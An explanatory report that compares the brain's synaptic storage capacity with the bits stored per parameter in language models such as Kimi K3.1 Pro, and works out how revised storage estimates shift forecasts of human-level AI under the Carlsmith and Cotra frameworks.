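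Suppose people who studied a text answer 90% of true-or-false questions about it correctly, while people who did not study it get 50%. The first group then retained about 0.53 bits per question (own calculation from Shannon's formula). Dividing the total bits by the study time gives a learning rate. Landauer found a rate of about two bits per second for every kind of material. At 16 waking hours a day for 70 years, that comes to 2.9 × 10⁹ bits, or about 370 megabytes (own calculation). Merkle gives Landauer's total as somewhat over 10⁹ bits and considers it accurate only to within a factor of ten.

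*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* makes a similar calculation with more generous assumptions. It assumes that a person learns day and night for 100 years at 10 bits per second, about the rate at which champions memorise a deck of cards. This comes to just under 4 gigabytes. The paper then adds at most 0.8 gigabytes for everything the genome could specify about the brain, for a total of about 5 gigabytes.

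At 4.7 bits per synapse, the brain's raw capacity is about 300,000 to 500,000 times Landauer's lifetime total. The difference between raw and usable capacity accounts for a factor of about 50 in this gap, but the central usable estimate of 3 terabytes is still about 8,000 times Landauer's total (own calculations).

One reason for the remaining gap is that a behavioural total measures what someone has learned, while an anatomical one measures how much the brain could store, and that capacity may never be filled. The brain may also store many copies of the same memory, which would protect the memory when individual synapses drift or disappear. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* suggests that spare capacity lets the brain store information inefficiently.

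Synapses also do more than hold facts. The brain needs an edge-detecting circuit for every point in the field of view, so it has many copies of essentially one design. The human retina has millions of neurons but only about 100 types, and a change to a single gene can alter the wiring in the same way in thousands of places. An anatomist would count every copy, although one description would cover them all.

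Behavioural tests also miss some kinds of learning. Merkle notes that Landauer did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle, and a quiz about particular sentences doesn't measure how much someone has learned about understanding speech in general. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* considers whether unconscious experience could shape synapses at a much higher rate, and finds no convincing account of how it would. The lack of an account is a reason to doubt the higher rate, but it doesn't set a firm upper limit, since nobody has measured how much information perceptual and motor skills contain. To fill 3 terabytes in 70 years, a person would have to store about 16,000 bits per waking second, 8,000 times Landauer's rate (own calculation).

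## Comparing the brain's total with AI models

Raw and usable capacity differ in AI models as well as brains, since a model's file is larger than the amount of information the model has learned. A ratio of brain capacity to model capacity is meaningful only if both figures measure the same kind of capacity.

### Which quantities to compare

The simplest comparison is between parameters and synapses. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters has about one parameter for every 86 synapses in a human brain (own calculation, assuming 2.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has used a ratio of this kind to argue that AI models may learn more efficiently than brains. This ratio requires no assumption about bits per synapse, but it doesn't measure how much information the model or the brain holds. For example, 2.8 trillion parameters fill 11.2 terabytes at 32 bits each and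 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each.

A model's file size corresponds to the brain's raw capacity, and the amount of information the model can reproduce after training corresponds to the brain's usable capacity. We can also ignore anatomy and compare the facts a model can state with the facts people can recall in tests like those Landauer reanalysed. The last two comparisons are closest to what a forecaster wants to know, but they require measuring how much a parameter stores.

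### How many bits a parameter stores

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, so a model could learn these facts only by memorising them. It takes 8.2 bits to specify one university out of 300, and 47.6 bits to specify all of a person's attributes. If a trained model gives the right university a probability of one half, it is still one bit short of certainty, so it has stored 7.2 of the 8.2 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li added up the bits stored, including the information in the names, and divided the total by the number of parameters.

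Models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. The information about one million people amounts to about 55 million bits, so a model needs roughly 27 million parameters to store it all (own calculation). After practising questions and answers about half of the people, the models could use what they had learned to answer questions about the other half, although models at the limit of their capacity lost some accuracy.

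The models stored 2 bits per parameter only after training on each fact 1,000 times, usually in different wording, compared with 1 bit after 100 exposures.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random sequences of 64 tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. Each token was drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits and a full sequence carried 704. If a trained model's predictions made it possible to encode a sequence in 100 bits, the model had memorised the other 604. The researchers trained each model on larger and larger sets of sequences until the total number of bits it memorised stopped rising.

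The total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with 32-bit instead of 16-bit parameters, average capacity rose by only about a third of a bit, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

This figure may be higher than 2 partly because of the amount of training. One of their models, with 6.86 million parameters, would have been trained about 57,000 times on a set of sequences just large enough to fill it (own calculation). The two tests also count different things. Allen-Zhu and Li did not count what the models learned about how to write a biography, although this took up some of the models' parameters.

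Several 2026 papers have repeated or varied these measurements. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained all 2.2 million parameters of a small model on random sequences and found that it stored 3.95 bits per parameter. Adapters, which are small sets of new parameters that developers add to a model without changing the rest, stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, depending on where in the model they sat. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter for memorising random labels, but presents this as an amount its models achieved, not as an upper limit.

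Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that earlier work underestimated how much models can store because it trained them too briefly and tuned the training too little. They trained small models on random facts, repeating each up to 40,000 times, and looked for the smallest model that could learn a whole set perfectly. They conclude that the number of facts a model can learn grows exponentially with its width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each token.

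That figure is much higher only because the conclusion leaves out the embedding table, which holds one row of parameters for each token and makes up 99% of the largest model. To hold all the facts, the other 4,617 parameters would have to store 152 bits each (own calculation). That is impossible for numbers with 32 bits or fewer, so most of the information must be in the table. When Basareh and colleagues count every parameter, they find 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest sets of facts, with signs that the figure has levelled off. This supports the estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge, even after far more training.

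### Storing parameters in fewer bits

If a parameter stores only 2 to 4 bits, most of the bits in a 16-bit number should be unnecessary. Developers make use of this through quantization, which stores parameters in fewer bits. Four bits allow 16 values, so parameters between −0.8 and 0.7 could each be rounded to the nearest 0.1. A parameter of 0.3172 would become 0.3. Eight bits allow 256 values, which makes the rounding errors much smaller.

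Eight bits per parameter are usually enough to preserve a model's knowledge and accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding their models to 8 bits did not reduce the knowledge they held, even in models that stored 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. *Towards Green AI* (2026) likewise finds that 8-bit models keep their accuracy across a range of benchmarks. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), two small models lost no measurable accuracy at 6 bits, but at 4 bits the 0.6-billion-parameter model lost 14.3 percentage points and the 1.7-billion-parameter model lost 5.6.

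Better methods and larger models lower the limit. *Any-Rate* (2026) tests a method on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which kept 95% of their 16-bit accuracy at an average of 3.5 bits and 69% at 2 bits. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 76 combinations of model, method and number of bits, and finds that the damage at a given number of bits can range from slight to severe. The point at which performance starts to fall therefore varies, but it is usually around 4 bits.

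Benchmark accuracy can also hide a loss of knowledge. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their models' parameters to 4 bits, capacity fell from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. They used one rounding method, applied after training, and suggested that training with the rounding in place might work better. *Linger and Lose* (2026) tests this by training models from scratch at several precisions, down to ternary parameters, which can only be −1, 0 or +1. The ternary models could lose more than half of their knowledge capacity while their benchmark scores hardly changed.

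A ternary parameter can hold at most log₂ 3, or 1.585, bits, as *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) notes, so a ternary model can't reach 2 bits per parameter. The ternary models in *Linger and Lose* learned the biographies and then forgot most of them later in training, which the paper attributes to instability. The ceiling did not cause this loss. As with synapses that have only two strengths, the difficulty lay more in learning with coarse values than in the number of values.

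### Precision and storage in both systems

Synapses and AI model parameters both store less information than their precision allows. The table compares the bits available in each one with the bits that a model can retrieve, or that theory suggests a brain could.

| Element | Bits available | Bits stored | Share (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit parameter, random sequences | 32 | 3.83 | 12% |
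| 16-bit parameter, random sequences | 16 | 3.51 | 22% |
| 8-bit parameter, biographies | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 4-bit parameter, biographies | 4 | 0.7 | 18% |
| Connection in a Hopfield network of 1,000 neurons | 4.6 | 0.138 | 3% |
| Hippocampal synapse | 4.7 | about 0.1 | 2% |

The stored bits for parameters come from experiments, whereas the 0.1 for a hippocampal synapse is a theoretical estimate, which the parallel can't confirm.

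The table also does not show that a parameter is inherently a better store than a synapse. The language models learned under favourable conditions, with each fact repeated hundreds or thousands of times and nothing else to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models on a mixture in which seven eighths of the text came from a much larger number of other biographies, each repeated too rarely to be learned. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of up to 20, from 1 bit per parameter to about 0.05 (own calculation), which is half the estimate for a synapse.

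Labeling the useful text reversed most of this loss. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful biography, capacity fell by only half compared with training without the useless text. The model had learned which text to remember. If a brain could select its memories in a similar way, it might use its synapses better than memory models based on random patterns suggest.

### A worked ratio for Kimi K3.1 Pro

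Kimi K3.1 Pro is a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, which would take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each. Moonshot released the weights for anyone to download in November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The model ranked first among open-weight models on Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on how well models carry out users' tasks, according to 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026).

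The actual file is probably much smaller. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which has the same number of parameters. Willison (2026) puts the K3 download at 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter (own calculation). Moonshot AI's documentation, *Kimi K3*, says that the model's parameters are rounded to 4 bits and that the company trained it with this rounding from fine-tuning onward. Despite the rounding, K3 scored 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, about the same as the leading closed models of mid-2026 in Moonshot's comparison.

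At 2 bits per parameter, K3.1 Pro could store 5.6 × 10¹² bits, or 0.7 terabytes. If rounding its parameters to 4 bits reduced capacity as much as it did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, the total would be about 0.25 terabytes. The 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues found for random sequences would give 1.26 terabytes (own calculations). No one has measured storage capacity directly in a model of this size, and all three values are extrapolations from models thousands of times smaller.

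The further training that turned K3 into K3.1 Pro probably added little to the total. It was mostly reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Tan and colleagues compared this with training on worked answers. At the same accuracy on three-digit addition, the model trained with reinforcement learning stored about a third as much information specific to the training examples. When the researchers planted secret numbers in the answers, that model stored none of them, because it almost never guessed a secret and so never received a reward for one.

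The table compares the model's file size with the brain's raw capacity, and the information the model stores with the brain's usable capacity. The assumptions are 2.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses in the brain, a 1.56-terabyte model file and 2 bits of stored information per parameter.

| Bits per synapse | Brain total | AI quantity of the same kind | Brain ÷ model (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, usable | 3 TB | 0.7 TB stored | 4 |
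| 0.5, usable | 15 TB | 0.7 TB stored | 21 |
| 1, raw | 30 TB | 1.56 TB file | 19 |
| 4.7, raw | 141 TB | 1.56 TB file | 90 |
| 8, raw | 240 TB | 1.56 TB file | 154 |

Assuming that synapses have 26 levels (4.7 bits) instead of two (1 bit) raises the raw ratio from 19 to 90. But the raw ratio also depends on the model's file format. If Moonshot distributed the model at 16 bits per parameter, the ratio of 90 would fall to 25, although the larger file would contain no more knowledge.

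The usable ratio doesn't have this problem, but it is very uncertain. At a plausible 0.01 to 1 usable bit per synapse, the brain's usable total is 0.4 to 43 times what K3.1 Pro stores (own calculation). The model may already store more than a brain can usably hold, or only a few percent as much.

Comparing different kinds of quantities widens the range further. Dividing the brain's usable capacity of 3 terabytes by the 5.6-terabyte size of the model's 16-bit file gives a ratio of 0.5, while dividing the brain's raw capacity of 240 terabytes by the 0.7 terabytes the model stores gives 343 (own calculations). A forecaster who doesn't specify which quantities the ratio compares could use it to support almost any conclusion.

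### Facts compared with facts

At Landauer's rate, a person retains about 2.9 × 10⁹ bits in 70 years. A model would need about 1.5 billion parameters to store that much at 2 bits each, and K3.1 Pro could hold 5.6 × 10¹² bits, about 1,900 times as much (own calculations). In comparisons based on anatomy, by contrast, the brain usually has the larger capacity.

The factor of 1,900 overstates how much more the model knows than a person, because it compares what the model could store with what a person retains. The model knows less than it could store because its training text mentions many facts only a few times, and much of the text is of little use. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. A model that had learned everything in them, and nothing else, would hold at most five times Landauer's total for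 what a person retains (own calculation).

The biography experiments don't measure a model's grammar, arithmetic or reasoning, much as Landauer's total leaves out skills. The comparison is therefore fair for factual memory. It suggests that leading models already store more facts than any individual, but it can't show how much storage other human abilities need.

### Closed models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not disclose the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation for them. In their paper, Allen-Zhu and Li could cite only rumours that GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tries to estimate the size of closed models from how many facts they can recall, using the 2 to 4 bits per parameter found in earlier work as its theoretical basis.

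Such estimates can only be rough, because storage per parameter depends on the training data. In the biography experiments, a tenfold difference in how often a model saw its facts changed storage per parameter by a factor of two, and useless training text changed it by much more. A model that recalls twice as many facts could therefore have twice as many parameters or better training data. At 2 bits per parameter, a model would need about 12 trillion parameters to store 3 terabytes (own calculation), and there is no public evidence of whether any closed model is that large.

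### What the ratio leaves out

Much of the brain does work that a language model doesn't have to do, such as controlling muscles, keeping the body upright and regulating breathing and temperature. Between 22% and 56% of the synapses in AI Impacts' count lie outside the neocortex, and parts of the neocortex also control movement. At 0.1 bit per synapse, the neocortex alone has a usable capacity of about 1.75 terabytes, which lowers the ratio to K3.1 Pro from 4 to 2.5 (own calculation). It is unclear how much further the ratio should fall, because nobody can cleanly separate the synapses for thinking from those for seeing and moving. A forecast about robots should not subtract the synapses for movement.

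An AI model can also look things up. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic problems, K3 answered 43.5% of the questions correctly without tools and 56.0% with them, using the same parameters. It can also take in up to a million tokens of text at once, enough for several long books. Search results and supplied text are outside the file, so a model that uses them well needs to memorise less. People use libraries and search engines too, so a fair comparison has to give both people and the model access to outside information, or neither.

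K3's mixture-of-experts design also complicates the comparison. Many of its parameters form separate blocks, or experts, and the model chooses a few of them for each token. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, and in total 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, or 3.7%. All of the parameters count toward storage. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts, which used 8.8% of their parameters at a time, and found that they stored only 1.3 times less per parameter than ordinary models. The same reduction would lower the estimate for K3.1 Pro from 0.7 to 0.54 terabytes, whereas counting only the active parameters would lower it to 0.026 (own calculations). Only the active parameters count toward computation, because they determine how much arithmetic each token takes.

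Finally, any number of copies of a model can use the same weights. A thousand copies of K3.1 Pro can do a thousand times as much work as one, but they all share the same 0.7 terabytes of parameters, whereas a thousand people together know far more than any one of them because each has different memories. If Moonshot trains a new fact into the weights, every copy that uses the new version has it, while people would each have to learn it separately.

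## Calculating how far a new storage figure moves a forecast

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to match humans once companies can supply enough of some resource, such as memory or computation. If the supply grows by a factor of g each year and a new measurement multiplies the requirement by k, the expected date moves by

Δt = ln k / ln g

years. After t years the supply has grown by gᵗ, so this is the time it takes to grow by the extra factor of k. For k = 4.7, the delay is 1.1 years if supply quadruples every year and 4.5 years if it doubles every two years. If k is less than 1, the date moves closer.

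A synapse with 26 levels holds 4.7 times as many bits as a binary one, but k is 4.7 only if something AI developers have to supply rises by the same factor. That could be storage, the operations needed to run a brain-like system, or the size of the model they have to train.

For g, Astral Codex Ten reports figures from Epoch, a research group that used data from 2020 to 2025 and AI companies' plans. The computation used in the largest training runs grows 3.6-fold a year. Better algorithms also make each operation about three times as useful every year, so "effective computation" grows 10.7-fold a year. A factor of 4.7 takes 1.2 years to make up at the first rate and about eight months at the second (own calculation).

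### Disks and fast memory

In 2015, AI Impacts estimated that storage matching the brain's would cost $300 to $3,000, between 1/20,000,000 and 1/70,000 of its estimate for the cost of matching the brain's computation. Computation has since become much cheaper. Carlsmith (2020) reports in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that a V100 chip cost about $10,000 and performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is probably enough to match a brain, which would take ten of these chips, costing about $100,000. At the 2015 disk price, 100 terabytes of storage would add 3% to that cost (own calculation).

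Storage is therefore no longer such a tiny fraction of the cost, but it is still cheap in absolute terms. At $30 per terabyte, the disks for a brain with binary synapses cost $900, and those for a brain with 26-level synapses cost $4,230. Even at $100 per terabyte, the larger set would cost about $14,000 (own calculations). No AI company is waiting for disks to become affordable, so a larger storage requirement causes no delay if the supply still exceeds it.

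Disks, however, are too slow to run a model from. A large model reads billions of parameters for every token, and five 20-terabyte disks that each read 250 megabytes per second would take 22 hours to read 100 terabytes once (own calculation). Developers therefore keep the parameters in fast memory next to the processors. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a server rack with 72 AI chips, has 288 gigabytes of this memory per chip, or 20.7 terabytes in total, so holding 100 terabytes takes five racks. Assuming a round $4 million per rack, they would cost $20 million, including the processors.

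| Bits per synapse | Brain total | Disks at $30 per terabyte | Racks needed (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, usable | 3 TB | $90 | 1, about 15% full |
| 1, raw | 30 TB | $900 | 2 |
| 4.7, raw | 141 TB | $4,230 | 7 |
| 8, raw | 240 TB | $7,200 | 12 |

Running a single copy of a brain-sized model would take more chips for memory than for arithmetic. Each chip in the rack can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, five times what Carlsmith considers probably enough for a brain, but holding 100 terabytes takes 348 chips. A company could use the spare processing power to run many copies from the same parameters. Five racks could do the arithmetic for about 1,800 copies, if each copy needed little memory of its own (own calculations). Finer synaptic strengths would therefore increase the minimum machine size much more than the cost per copy. The largest AI data centres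 already have thousands of racks, so needing seven racks instead of two would not delay them.

Memory can still limit what researchers do with a given computer. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich whose synaptic strengths would have filled 10,000 terabytes. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so the program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step, which required extra computation.

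### Whether finer strengths need more operations

Carlsmith asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. His main method adds up the computation needed to reproduce the signals that pass between cells. It starts with the number of spikes that arrive at synapses:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second

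The spike rate is lower than in many earlier estimates, some of which assumed 100 per second. Recordings tend to favor the most active neurons, so Carlsmith relied more on evidence from the brain's energy supply. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

In the simplest model, each arriving spike changes the receiving neuron's voltage by the synaptic strength, which takes one addition, or 1 FLOP, to compute. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP because the effect of a spike also rises and fades over time. One researcher had allotted 40 FLOP for that, and the rest is a margin for other processes the simple model omits. Multiplying the number of arrivals per second by 1 to 100 FLOP gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

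A simulation also has to work out when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but the simulation might update every neuron a thousand times a second, while it has to update a synapse only when a spike arrives. For each neuron, a simple model needs 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP per second, and the more detailed Hodgkin–Huxley model needs about a million. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is roughly 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (own calculation), still within the range. Some neural networks that imitate single neurons very closely need 10⁷ to 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for each cell, which would take the total far above the range.

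Carlsmith finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible and gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain requires more than 10²¹. These are estimates of how much would be enough, so a more efficient design might need less. He also made estimates by scaling up artificial systems that imitate the retina or visual cortex, and by calculating how much computation the brain's energy supply could physically support. Neither method uses the number of bits a synapse stores.

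In the main method, bits per synapse affect only the precision of each operation. Adding a synapse's effect to a neuron's voltage is one operation, whether the synapse has two possible strengths or 26. Carlsmith cites the 4.7-bit measurement as evidence of how precise the numbers must be, and guesses that 8 bits are adequate. Eight bits can represent 256 levels, almost ten times the 26 found in the hippocampus.

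Lower precision can still save money, because chips typically perform about twice as many operations per second when the numbers have half as many bits. If binary synapses allowed 4-bit arithmetic and 26 levels required 8-bit arithmetic, k would be about 2, which would delay the forecast date by six or seven months at 3.6-fold annual growth (own calculation). But a simulation also has to represent the neuron's voltage precisely enough. Carlsmith quotes an estimate that this takes 6 to 7 bits, so the simulation might need 8-bit arithmetic even if every synapse were binary, in which case k would be 1 and the date would not move.

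Finer strengths could add operations indirectly if synapses needed hidden states to protect them. Benna and Fusi model a synapse as a chain of connected beakers, each changing about four times more slowly than the one before. A program that updated the slower beakers less often would need only about a third more updates than one that updated the first beaker alone (own calculation). This is small compared with the factor of 10,000 between the ends of Carlsmith's range.

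### How Cotra's report sets the size of a model

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when companies could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. It takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second as its central estimate for the brain and multiplies this by ten to allow for AI designs that still seemed crude in 2020. A transformative model would therefore perform about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second at human speed.

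To convert that into a number of parameters, Cotra looked at existing neural networks, which typically perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass (one run through the network). A model working at human speed might need 0.1 to 10 passes per second. People speak about 2.5 words per second and read about four, and skilled people can react within a tenth of a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, which implies 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra used about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives a central estimate of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

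The computation needed for training is then

training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ

F is the model's FLOP per second and P is its number of parameters. H is the effective horizon, roughly how many seconds the model has to act before it can learn how well it did. K × Pᵅ is the number of such periods it needs for training, with K and α estimated from earlier models. H can be as short as one token for predicting text, and could be years for abilities that evolution shaped over whole generations. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty, and the median requirement ranges from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP depending on its value.

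This calculation does not use the number of bits per synapse, though it does depend on the number of synapses, which helps determine the brain's FLOP per second. Cotra also uses the firing rate at synapses as one of several reasons for assuming 0.1 to 10 passes per second. The parameter count comes out close to the number of synapses, but she uses that as a comparison, not as a premise. Another of the report's anchors does use a biological store of information, but it sets the number of parameters near the number of bytes in the human genome, which a new measurement of synapses would not change.

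A forecaster could make the forecast depend on storage by requiring a model to store as much as a brain. At 2 bits per parameter, matching binary synapses would take 1.2 × 10¹⁴ parameters and matching 26-level synapses would take 5.6 × 10¹⁴. Cotra's central estimate, 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, lies between the two. That many parameters could hold about 2.5 bits for every synapse in the brain, more than the 0.01 to 1 bit per synapse that a brain can plausibly use. At 0.1 usable bit per synapse, the model would need 1.2 × 10¹³ parameters, 25 times fewer than Cotra assumed (own calculations).

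### When training grows faster than the model

A model with 4.7 times as many parameters usually needs more than 4.7 times as much computation to train. Each pass takes more arithmetic, and the larger model also needs more training data. Cotra's report set α at about 0.8, so if F rises in proportion to P, training computation grows as P¹·⁸. Later research on language models put α closer to 1, so training computation would grow roughly as P².

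A mixture-of-experts design like Kimi K3's can avoid much of this increase. K3 performs about 0.07 FLOP per stored parameter per token (own calculation, counting two FLOP per active parameter), far below Cotra's range of 1 to 100. If developers added storage without adding arithmetic per pass, training compute would grow only as fast as the amount of data.

The table applies the rule to a model with 4.7 times as many parameters.

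| What grows with model size | Training computation multiplied by | Delay at 10.7-fold growth | Delay at 3.6-fold growth | Delay if supply doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only, in proportion | 4.7 | 0.7 years | 1.2 years | 4.5 years |
| Arithmetic in proportion, data as P⁰·⁸ | 16 | 1.2 years | 2.2 years | 8.0 years |
| Arithmetic and data, both in proportion | 22 | 1.3 years | 2.4 years | 8.9 years |

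All the delays are this report's own calculations. A forecaster can also apply the rule directly to model size, using the growth rate of model size instead. If training computation grows as the square of model size, a 10.7-fold increase in computation allows a model only 3.3 times as large, and the delay is again 1.3 years. Squaring k and also using the slower growth rate would count the same effect twice.

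The choice between growth rates of 10.7 and 3.6 depends on what the forecaster believes about algorithms. Some algorithmic progress consists of getting the same ability from a smaller model. A forecaster who assumes that a machine must store as many bits as a brain can't count that progress, but can still count better algorithms that reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given size. The appropriate growth rate for that forecaster is between the two.

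The effect also depends on what the forecaster assumed before. The next table shows several possible corrections, assuming that training computation grows as the square of model size.

| Correction to bits per synapse | Model size multiplied by | Shift at 10.7-fold growth | Shift at 3.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 raw bit → 4.7 raw bits | 4.7 | 1.3 years later | 2.4 years later |
| 8 raw bits → 4.7 raw bits | 0.59 | 0.4 years earlier | 0.8 years earlier |
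| Binary → continuous, usable capacity of a perceptron | 2.4 | 0.7 years later | 1.4 years later |
| Binary → continuous, usable capacity of a Hopfield network | 1.4 | 0.3 years later | 0.5 years later |
| 1 raw bit → 0.1 usable bit | 0.1 | 1.9 years earlier | 3.6 years earlier |

These are also this report's own calculations. Replacing raw capacity with usable capacity shifts the forecast most, and it brings the date closer. A forecaster who had assumed one raw bit and now accepts both the 26 levels and the low usable share should therefore move the date earlier, even though the 26 levels alone would move it later.

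### Why the growth rate matters more

Errors in g change a forecast more than errors in k because the forecast has to cover a large gap. Astral Codex Ten describes the gap from GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, as about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it would take 21.6 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold growth (own calculation). This roughly ten-year difference is much larger than the delay from any of the storage corrections.

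Cotra made this error in 2020. According to Astral Codex Ten, her figures implied that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, which was too low mainly because she expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year and they improved by 200%. She had relied largely on a study of image classifiers, an easy task on which researchers had less room to improve. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, gave a median of 2043. With Epoch's growth figures, it gives 2030.

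Cotra's own forecasts have moved in the same direction. Her median went from 2050 in the 2020 report to 2040 in 2022, partly because she had come to think that automating AI research would be enough to transform the world. In March 2026, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and thought it much more likely within three to five years. She defined full automation as the point where a company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by only 25%.

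She made the March forecast in response to the performance of AI agents on software tasks. In January she had expected that by December they would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours. By February, the best measured model had reached about 12 hours, and she raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours.

By November, Cotra (2026) judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's AI progress had reached at least twice its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within a year.

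Faster progress also shortens the delay from a storage correction. Lifland and colleagues report an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. If doubling the rate of progress doubles the exponential growth rate of effective computation, the 1.3-year delay for a model with 4.7 times as many parameters falls to about eight months. The delay would be about twelve months at 1.3 times the historical rate and five months at 3 times (own calculations). Eight months is a substantial change to a forecast for next year, though it would have made little difference to a forecast for 2050.

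## Whether brain storage says anything about when human-level AI arrives

A larger estimate of brain storage implies a later date for human-level AI only if a machine needs about as much storage as a brain. Forecasters disagree about whether it does, and some critics think no measurement of the brain can help predict the date.

### The brain as proof that some amount is enough

A human brain thinks at a human level with limited storage, so that much storage must be enough if it is organised the right way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, accepts this much even in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, his 2021 essay attacking brain-based forecasts. He expects human-level AI eventually because human brains show that the problem has a solution.

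The brain shows that a machine with as much storage as the brain could have enough to match a human, but another design might need less. In raw capacity, the brain stores about 30 terabytes if synapses are binary and 141 terabytes if they have 26 levels. Measuring synapses changes our estimate of the brain's storage, but not the minimum a machine would need, which depends on what designs are possible. A forecaster who was certain that 30 terabytes was enough can now be certain only that 141 is, but has no evidence that 30 is too little.

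The guarantee becomes stronger if the brain can't use all its raw capacity, because human-level intelligence then needs no more than the part the brain can use. If that usable capacity is about 3 terabytes, then about 3 terabytes is enough, though the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

A higher B should still move a forecast a little, because R could then be larger than the forecaster had allowed. Suppose the forecaster thought R was equally likely, on a logarithmic scale, to lie anywhere between 0.1 terabytes and the brain's total. Raising that total from 30 to 141 terabytes, a factor of 4.7, raises the median requirement from 1.7 to 3.8 terabytes, a factor of 2.2. If training computation grows as the square of model size, and effective computation grows 10.7-fold a year, the delay is about eight months, half of what it would be if the requirement also rose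 4.7-fold (own calculation).

The full factor applies only if a machine's requirement rises in proportion to the brain's storage. Some connection is plausible because synapses take up space and energy, and evolution would be unlikely to preserve precision that used them without helping the animal. But the precision may serve a purpose that a computer doesn't have. Synapses, unlike computer files, drift from day to day, so they may need fine control or spare copies to keep a memory.

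Yudkowsky argues that an exact device can imitate a noisy one with little computation, while a noisy device needs many parts to imitate an exact one. He also notes that a typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do many things in parallel that a fast chip could do in sequence. For both reasons, he expects a well-designed machine to need fewer operations than a brain.

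### Would hidden storage push the date back?

If neurons store information inside themselves, estimates based on synapses are too low, and some researchers conclude that human-level AI is further away than it looks. Stuart Hameroff (2014), in *Consciousness, Microtubules, & 'Orch OR'*, makes the best-known version of this argument. Hameroff is an anaesthesiologist who thinks that consciousness arises in microtubules. He recalls that AI researchers used to estimate the brain's computation from its synapses:

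10¹¹ neurons × 10³ synapses × 10² signals per second = 10¹⁶ operations per second

Hameroff instead counted a billion tubulins, the building blocks of microtubules, in each neuron and assumed that each switches ten million times a second. That gives 10¹⁶ operations per second per neuron and 10²⁷ for the brain. He writes that the new total pushed the target for brain equivalence "far into the future". If the computation a machine needs rose by the same factor of 10¹¹, the delay would be 73 years if available computation doubled every two years, or 20 years if it grew 3.6-fold annually (own calculation).

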